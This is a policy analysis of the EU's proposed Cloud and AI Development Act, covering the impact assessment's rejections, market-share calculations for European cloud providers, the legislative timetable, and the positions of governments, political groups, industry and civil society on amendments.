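Higher prices could add to costs every year. The staff cite a consultancy's estimate that list prices for sovereign clouds are 10–30% above those for ordinary ones, and their own comparison of six Amazon services found an average premium of 15%. But these figures mostly describe American companies' sovereign services. In tenders, the staff found prices for sovereign services ranging from 10% lower to 12% higher. European providers say that sovereignty need not raise their prices, which is plausible because they do not need to separate a European service from a foreign parent.

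### Two rejections and a positive opinion

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) rejected the impact assessment twice before accepting it.

The Board received the first version on 10 December 2025 and gave a negative opinion after its meeting of 14 January 2026. It found that the staff had not properly explained why European providers were weak or clearly defined "sovereign" solutions. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and asked for a better justification of the market share target. The staff responded with the path described above, which shows how the share might approach 30% but does not justify choosing 30% as the target.

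The staff submitted a second version on 25 February, and the Board rejected that too. It said the main measures were still too vague to assess, the benefits appeared overestimated, and the costs of the transition were missing. The Board also noted that the staff acknowledged choosing some assumptions arbitrarily. These assumptions, which included the increase in market share and the extra price of sovereign services, appeared to drive the results. The Board concluded that the study did "not adequately inform the decision-making".

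A second negative opinion is normally final, but the responsible department can ask for political guidance on whether to continue. The staff made major changes and submitted a third version on 30 April. They replaced a single sovereignty standard, which had needed exemptions, with the four levels. They also added an annex on migration costs and described the wider economic benefits mostly in words instead of numbers. The four levels, which are central to CADA, entered the impact assessment only a few months before the Commission published the proposal.

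The Board gave a positive opinion on 8 May, with reservations. It asked for total costs that reflect migration and its uncertainties, and for a better discussion of whether the split of use cases between the levels was representative. It also asked for more detail on the unfinished cybersecurity certificate, open source and the award criteria.

The staff added migration to the totals and replaced the award criteria that the Board had seen. Those criteria were based on whether the EU depended on a particular country, with a threshold of 50%. The new criteria, now in Article 32, are for Union added value, and the Board's opinion does not cover them. The staff did not change the cost estimates when they replaced the criteria.

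The survey behind the comparison of policy options is older still, from August and September 2025, and covers the original options, before the four levels existed. Of the 119 respondents, 114 were businesses and only five were public authorities. The compulsory package scored highest overall. For public authorities, a voluntary scheme scored higher when the staff weighted all types of impact equally, but slightly lower when they gave more weight to sovereignty.

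The positive opinion is decent evidence that the study improved, but it does not support the 30% target. The staff dealt with the objection about market share mainly by dropping the figure from their calculations, so the estimates of costs and savings neither depend on it nor make it more likely.

### How much of the market the rules would move

A rough calculation shows how far the purchasing rules could take European providers on their own. It multiplies the public sector's part of the market by the part of public spending that must go to European providers. It then subtracts what they already have:

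direct gain = public part of the market × part reserved × (1 − current European share)

The staff assume that the public sector buys 14% of cloud services and that 10% of its use cases need level 3 or 4. If European providers already have 15% of this business and win the rest, they gain 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 1.2 percentage points of the whole market. Their total share would rise from 15% to 16.2%.

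| Public spending that goes entirely to European providers | Part of the whole market | Gain | Resulting European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1.4% | 1.2 points | 16.2% |
| Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 4.2% | 3.6 points | 18.6% |
| All public cloud spending | 14% | 11.9 points | 26.9% |

The 14% is an assumption, and the European Commission's staff also consider 10% and 16%. Even if the public sector bought a fifth of all cloud services, levels 3 and 4 would cover only 2% of the market. In a similar calculation, the staff expect a market of €320 billion in 2030, of which about €4.5 billion would be open only to providers under EU control. They do not compare this with the 30% target.

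The second row assumes, favourably to CADA, that no American-controlled company would win any business at level 2. The last row shows the limit of any policy aimed only at public buyers. Even if every public body in the EU bought only from European providers, the European share would be below 27% if private customers changed nothing.

The calculation assumes that spending is proportional to the number of use cases, which may well be wrong. If each use case at levels 3 and 4 cost three times as much as the average one at the lower levels, those levels would account for 25% of public spending and the gain would be 3 points. But office software for a whole ministry is expensive and could well stay at level 1.

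The public sector's share of the market could also grow. Only about 30% of public-sector use cases are in the cloud today, and the staff think another 30% could move there. If this doubled public spending while private spending stayed the same, the public share would rise from 14% to about 25%, and the gain from levels 3 and 4 would be about 2 points. European providers can probably win new cloud users more easily than existing ones. The companies the staff interviewed said they were counting on large, critical systems that are not yet in the cloud.

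None of these adjustments brings the direct effect close to 15 points. The outcome would depend mostly on purchases that CADA leaves open.

### Whether private customers would follow

If public bodies did only what levels 3 and 4 required, European providers would need 31% of the private market to reach 30% overall, about twice what they have now.

The European Commission's staff expect a signalling effect, in which a provider that hosts police files could use this to persuade a bank or a hospital group that it is reliable. The early American contracts are a good precedent, and €4.5 billion a year is large even compared with the Pentagon's six-year, $9 billion contract. But the European money would be spread over 27 countries and probably thousands of contracts, so few providers could count on a single customer as large as the Pentagon.

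Article 31 could add some pressure, especially if the Commission made its assessments compulsory for private companies in highly critical sectors. Its staff counted 25,600 such companies. An assessment alone would take a company 20 to 110 working days and might well end with a decision to stay with Microsoft.

There is some evidence of demand for sovereign cloud services. The staff cite a survey in which 84% of European cloud users said they already used these services or planned to, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the sovereign cloud infrastructure market will grow by 38% a year. Aircraft maker Airbus is also moving critical work to such services. But non-European companies such as Amazon and Oracle also sell sovereign clouds, and the staff expect today's market leaders to capture much of the new demand.

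France's SecNumCloud scheme is a more direct test of whether an official label attracts customers. According to the staff, few cloud services have adopted it, most European customers do not know the benefits of European services, and talk of sovereignty has not yet brought European providers meaningful commercial success. An EU-wide label might do better because it would be better known and easier to use across borders, but the French experience is a reason to expect a modest effect.

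Large companies matter most because they account for 60% of the market, and they seem less interested in European providers than smaller companies are. In the Commission's consultation, 88% of small and medium-sized companies supported a sovereignty criterion for public purchases, compared with 31% of large companies. This is weak evidence because only 17 small and medium-sized companies and 49 large ones answered, and the question was about public purchases, not the companies' own. But it fits the Commission staff's expectation that large companies would mostly keep their international providers.

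Small companies look more promising, since only 42–59% of them use the cloud, depending on size. The staff hope a support programme would bring many of them to European providers, but its funding would depend on the next EU budget.

### What public bodies would have to choose freely

In the staff's path to 30%, European providers have 55.6% of public spending in 2035. Levels 3 and 4 would give them only 10% of that spending. Even if they also won everything at level 2, they would need about 37% of the spending at level 1, where American providers could compete freely, to reach 55.6%.

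Public bodies could choose European providers without being required to, and some already do. The Commission awarded its sovereign cloud tender to four European bidders, and Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's software. The points for Union added value could also decide close contests, though only in tenders for innovative services. Joint purchasing might have a larger effect, because one contract for many authorities could give a European provider a large and steady income. But the participating authorities would decide what to buy, and they could instead negotiate a better price with a hyperscaler.

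The most important uncertainty in the public sector is probably whether Article 30 lets authorities choose to demand more than level 1. If it does, a determined government could move far more than 10% of its spending, but if level 1 is the most they can demand, CADA would make its own target harder to reach.

### Whether European providers could meet the demand

European providers seem able to offer most of what public bodies need. The European Commission's staff compared three of them with the three hyperscalers and found broadly equivalent services for computing, storage, networks and managing software containers. They also found credible European and open source office software. The gaps are in platforms for building AI, tools that run code without the customer managing a server, and integrated data analysis.

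European providers' smaller catalogues are less of a problem than they appear, because public administrations use about twenty services on average. But customers whose needs no single European provider can meet must often combine several, each with its own tools and procedures. Few products make this easy, and authorities with small IT departments would have the most difficulty.

The number of suppliers also looks sufficient at the lower levels. The staff count 226 providers with headquarters in the EU and 59 from outside it that could qualify for level 1 or 2. The 226 EU providers could also reach level 3 if they chose to. Very few European companies can currently meet level 4, but the staff expect more to do so soon.

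The cost of reaching a higher level varies widely. One European provider told the staff that adapting its existing services would cost €20–40 million. Another, which specialises in sovereign services, cited a total investment of €1.5 billion, including hardware. These figures come from two companies' confidential business plans, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but they suggest that an established provider could reach a higher level without rebuilding its cloud.

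Growing to 30% of the market would be much harder than serving levels 3 and 4. The staff cite estimates that the European market will grow from €70 billion in 2022 to over €200 billion in 2028, or about 19% a year. If that rate continued, European providers would have to increase their revenue by about 28% a year, or more than elevenfold in total, to double their share in ten years. They would have to finance this growth while the hyperscalers spent far more and leased much of the new data centre space in advance.

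Précsényi, an executive at the software company Elastic, warns in *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act* that the higher levels could take effect before enough services exist to meet them. Governments would then be publicly committed to autonomy but unable to enforce their own rules. The risk is serious at level 4 and smaller at level 3. The exceptions in Article 30 would prevent a complete deadlock, but contracts could stay with American providers, and the shortage would reduce the already small direct gain for European ones.

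Précsényi also fears that levels 3 and 4 could confine successful European companies to Europe if auditors treated foreign customers, staff or shareholders as signs of foreign control. This seems unlikely under the present text, because foreign customers, staff or small shareholders would not normally have decisive influence over the company. The problem is more likely for companies that need a lot of capital. A European provider that sold a controlling stake to American investors to pay for new data centres would lose its level 3 grade and the public customers the law was meant to bring it.

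## Amending the proposal in Parliament and Council

Parliament and the Council can still change any part of CADA, and many organisations have asked for changes. In early December 2026, both were working on their positions. Ireland, which chairs most of the Council's meetings until the end of the year, was revising the Commission's text.

### The timetable

According to Parliament's summary of the file, which has the number 2026/0138(COD), Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council. An amendment therefore needs the support of both. The usual steps are as follows:

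1. A parliamentary committee appoints a lead negotiator, the rapporteur, who drafts amendments. The other political groups appoint "shadow rapporteurs" to negotiate for them. The committee votes, and the full Parliament can then confirm or change the result.
2. In the Council, national officials go through the articles while the presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts compromises. The governments then agree on a common position.
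3. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council settle on one text with the Commission's help.
4. Both institutions formally adopt it.

CADA is still in the first two steps. In July, the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group, chose the Italian MEP Nicola Zingaretti as their shadow rapporteur, as Magenta (2026) reported in *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*. Despite the headline's wording, he negotiates only for his group and does not draft Parliament's report.

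The Irish presidency aims to submit a progress report by the end of 2026, according to Karniyevich and Fazlioglu in *The EU's proposed CADA*. A progress report updates ministers on the talks without committing any government to a text. Lithuania takes over the presidency in January 2027 and Greece in July, so both will have had a chance to rewrite the Irish draft if the negotiations end in late 2027 as planned.

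That would be about 19 months after the proposal. Negotiators needed 16 months to agree on the Data Act and almost 32 for the AI Act. The plan is therefore possible, but it leaves little time for another dispute like the one over foreign ownership in the cybersecurity certificate for cloud services.

The Commission also has influence over amendments, although it has no vote on them. Under the EU treaties, the Council generally needs unanimity to change a proposal against the Commission's will. The main exception is the formal conciliation procedure, which the institutions now rarely reach. Amendments that take powers away from the Commission could therefore be particularly difficult to pass.

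### The Irish draft and the other governments

*Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) argues that Ireland's revisions would make it easier for large American companies to qualify as "sovereign", as industry lobbyists have demanded. Wade opposes the expansion of data centres and is not neutral, but even a small change of this kind could matter a great deal.

If the Council amended level 2 to require only reasonable measures against foreign access to customer data, Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud would probably qualify. By the Commission staff's estimate, American-controlled providers could then compete for 90% of public use cases. The legal dispute over level 2 would also largely disappear.

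When Ireland took over the presidency, more than 70 academics asked it to withdraw from the negotiations on certain digital laws because they doubted its impartiality. The concern is understandable, since Microsoft and Google run their European businesses from Ireland. In its programme, however, the Irish government calls CADA "a key pillar of the EU's approach to digital sovereignty".

The country holding the Council presidency also needs other governments' votes to pass a position. In October 2026, during Ireland's presidency, 24 of the 27 governments supported the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens several digital laws. Wade writes that campaigners warned it would give technology companies more scope to train AI on personal data. If the Council adopts a lenient version of CADA, it will be because many governments wanted or accepted one.

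The Dutch government would need allies to protect its freedom to set stricter requirements. France is the most likely opponent of a lenient text, because it already excludes American-controlled companies from its own certificate for trusted cloud services. A qualified majority requires at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, so a group of four or more countries with over 35% of the population can block a text. France and the Netherlands together have about 19%. With Germany, they would have almost 38% and need only one more country.

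Germany's vote could therefore be decisive. A blocking minority can stop a weak text, but these governments would have to persuade many others to pass a stricter one.

### The political groups in Parliament

MEPs want CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies and to help its technology industry compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Almost everyone in Parliament can support both aims, but the political groups weigh them differently.

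Zingaretti wants to strengthen technological autonomy and competitiveness "without compromising our values". TechCentral.ie reports that the centrist Renew group said the proposal had to be "stronger" to make Europe more independent. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, wants simpler rules and better business conditions alongside digital sovereignty, according to *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception*. These brief public statements don't show how a group would vote on a particular article. Renew's "stronger" law could have stricter ownership rules, for example, or just more money for European companies.

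Parliament has been more specific about open source. Heise's *Digital liberation* reports that, before the Commission presented CADA, Parliament adopted a resolution supporting "public money, public code", the principle that authorities should release software they develop with tax money under free licences. To put this principle into CADA, Parliament would have to turn the option in Article 42 back into the obligation that an earlier draft reportedly contained.

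The resolution less directly supports Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion's "open source first" rule, which concerns what authorities buy and would require amending Article 41. The resolution is also not binding, even on the MEPs who voted for it.

### What the industry wants changed

In June, the technology industry group CCIA Europe attacked the proposal as discriminatory (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). On 13 October, as digital ministers met in Ireland, it released a study that put the cost of CADA's sovereignty rules at €115 billion, which *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) describes as six times the Commission's estimate.

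The comparison seems to use the top of the Commission's range, since Commission staff expect the proposal to cost public authorities €4–18 billion. But the staff also calculated that moving every cloud application at levels 2, 3 and 4 would cost €86.3 billion, and CCIA's figure of €115 billion is only a third higher. The gap between €18 billion and €115 billion may therefore depend largely on how many authorities would have to leave American providers at level 2.

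This could make the study influential in the Council even among governments that distrust its sponsor. A stricter level 2 would help European providers more, but it would also make the higher cost estimates more realistic. A government that wants a strict rule will have to explain who pays for the migration, or allow more than the 12 months in Article 29 to complete it.

European providers support the law's aim and want it to favour them more clearly. Shortly before the proposal, thirteen companies, including OVHcloud, Nextcloud and Proton, signed a letter with the slogan "Build European, buy European, protect European". The letter, covered in TechRadar's *Our message is simple*, also had the support of NGOs and lawmakers. But "European" has a broader meaning in the slogan than in CADA. Proton is Swiss, so it would need a seat in the EU to get any grade, and while it remained under Swiss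 control, it could reach level 3 only if the Commission admitted Switzerland.

Gigas' *The awakening of the European sovereign cloud* reports that CISPE, the association of European cloud providers, warns that the law could become a mere declaration of intent if its deficiencies remain. CISPE criticises a loophole for European resellers. To close it, Parliament and the Council would have to extend the definition of a subcontractor in Annex II.

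Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, also supports the proposal's objectives. Six of its numbered amendments are meant to make the grading system more trustworthy and consistent, and it wants the law to work better for small companies too.

The German association Bitkom wants the four levels to reflect the sensitivity of each use case. This would need a small but important correction to Article 30, which, read literally, could require level 2 even for a hospital's payroll. If Parliament and the Council limited this requirement to the activities on the public order list, most of the hospital's routine software could stay at level 1. The correction would benefit American providers and hospitals with tight budgets.

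The American government could also influence the negotiations. Marcelin notes in the briefing for MEPs that the United States has increased its pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. This pressure concerns EU digital law in general, but stricter limits on American-controlled providers would be an obvious target.

### Civil society's objections

The harshest criticism came in October, in a commentary by Jan Penfrat and a colleague for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations (Penfrat, 2026). They concluded, in Penfrat's words, that CADA "represents everything that's wrong with Europe's current approach" to digital sovereignty. This criticism is broader than the Amsterdam researchers', and adding a few words to Article 30 would hardly answer it.

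Before the proposal, ARTICLE 19 had urged the Commission to concentrate on governance instead of building more infrastructure. Other campaigners want a moratorium on new large data centres. Thousands of people marched for one in Dublin in early November 2026, and there were protests in Amsterdam, Paris, Helsinki and Zaragoza. A moratorium would contradict the Commission's aim of tripling capacity, so the campaigners would need Parliament or the Council to reject most of Title III. They are more likely to get stricter conditions for the acceleration zones.

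Wade connects their complaint to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to take part in environmental decisions. The EU and all its Member States are parties to it, so MEPs who want more consultation could present their amendments as a way to meet an existing obligation. This might persuade colleagues who otherwise favour fast permits.

### The researchers' demands as amendments

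Most of the detailed demands on Title IV come from Warso and Irion, while the position paper adds the criticism of sustainability and social effects. Parliament and the Council could meet the main demands with fairly short changes to the European Commission's text:

| Demand | Possible change |
|---|---|
| **Higher levels beyond public order** | Delete the public order condition in Article 29 or define it broadly; write "at least" before "level 1" in Article 30 |
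| **Stricter admission of third countries** | Add a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition to Article 18 |
| **Limits on AI training** | Extend the ban in Annex II to all customer data and all providers, unless the public body explicitly authorises the training |
| **Independent oversight** | Let a board of national authorities settle disputes under Article 17; require independence as well as impartiality in Article 25 |
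| **Several providers by default** | Replace the duty to consider several providers in Article 29 with a duty to use them or give reasons |
| **Binding sustainability rules** | Add minimum values for energy and water use to Article 11 and make them a condition for using the zones |
| **Public participation** | Add residents and environmental groups to the consultation in Article 10; require public consultation on national strategies in Article 7 |

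The last two demands have the clearest institutional support. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other civil society groups, wants governments to designate acceleration zones only after assessing their effects on health, employment, energy and water. It also wants governments to consult social partners, civil society and consumer organisations on the national strategies.

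Parliament and the Council must consult the Committee but may ignore its advice. The extra assessment would also clash with Article 10, which would give governments only six months to designate their first zone. Parliament and the Council would have to extend that deadline or accept rather superficial assessments. Data centre operators, whose association EUDCA welcomed CADA, would probably resist a longer procedure.

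Data centre operators might like the Committee's proposal for a strict obligation on electricity network operators to tell applicants within six months how much connection capacity is available. A developer would find out much sooner that it should build elsewhere, although the wait for a connection in Frankfurt or Dublin would still be up to ten years.

Renew's call for a stronger law comes closest to Warso and Irion's demand to delete the public order threshold, though the group may have meant something else. CCIA Europe would certainly oppose deletion. The Commission probably would too, because it relies on public order to defend the higher levels under world trade rules. A broad definition of public order would therefore have a better chance. Adding "at least" to Article 30 should be easier still, because the Commission describes level 1 as a minimum in its explanatory memorandum.

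Industry groups disagree about admitting third countries. CCIA Europe opposes barriers to foreign vendors, and Bitkom wants openness to trusted partners. But Bitkom also asks for objective, transparent and verifiable criteria, so it would find it hard to object to a published assessment of each country. Warso and Irion's proposal would keep the six conditions as they are but make it harder for the Commission to apply them generously. Parliament has its own interest in the matter, because a committee of national representatives would vote on each admission and MEPs would have no veto.

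No EU institution seems to be sponsoring the limits on AI training yet. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus suggests that most governments are fairly relaxed about AI training on personal data. They may be stricter about their own data, and CADA would protect the files of ministries and hospitals. If the amendment fails, the Commission could add the limits later by changing the criteria in Annex II through a delegated act.

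An independent board would face more resistance, because the Commission would lose its power to decide disputes between national authorities. Some governments might like the idea, because their own authorities would sit on the board. Eurosmart also wants consistent grading, but that does not mean it supports a board. The demand could also be awkward for Ireland, whose authority would probably grade services from Microsoft and Google. In November, UN experts discussing data protection warned that regulators must be free from undue influence by the industries they oversee.

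Making several providers the default fits Parliament's resolution on reducing dependence on individual suppliers. Governments and municipalities would probably be the main opponents, because they would have to pay for a second system. Exempting small authorities would remove part of that opposition.

### Money and award criteria

Two further recommendations from the European Economic and Social Committee would strengthen CADA as industrial policy. The Committee wants the points for Union added value to carry significant weight in tenders, which would require Parliament and the Council to remove or rewrite the words "ancillary and not decisive" in Article 32. It also wants to turn the objective of awarding 25% of cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies into a shared requirement. Governments would then need a rule for years when too few of these companies submit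 good bids.

The Committee calls for CADA's financing to be "secured rather than assumed" and wants cloud and AI infrastructure to be a protected priority in the EU's next long-term budget. An amendment to CADA cannot do this alone, because EU governments decide on that budget separately and unanimously, with Parliament's consent. MEPs have also discussed a €10 billion European Sovereign Tech Fund, according to heise. The fund would be somewhat larger than the €7.8 billion Amazon is investing in its European Sovereign Cloud. Over a seven-year EU budget, it would provide about €1.4 billion a year, which would be a useful sum for open source projects.

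The Committee fears that public bodies could gradually lose the ability to oversee their AI and cloud systems, or to work without them when necessary, a risk the other participants mostly leave out. Parliament could respond by adding regular tests of emergency procedures to the risk assessments in Article 29. Such tests would be useful whether a hospital's provider was American or European.

### Reactions to the position paper

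Neither the Commission nor the large industry associations seem to have responded publicly to the position paper in the three weeks after the University of Amsterdam announced it. This is weak evidence about its influence, because the Commission rarely responds publicly to individual academic papers and MEPs often use such work without crediting it.

In the summary of the briefing for MEPs, which Parliament's research service updated on 18 November, Marcelin divides reactions to CADA into two groups. Several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and consider the proposal discriminatory. The Amsterdam researchers and EDRi fit neither group because they are European critics who think the law would do too little about Europe's dependence. An MEP who read only that summary could easily overlook their criticism and conclude that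 the pressure for amendments comes almost entirely from American companies.
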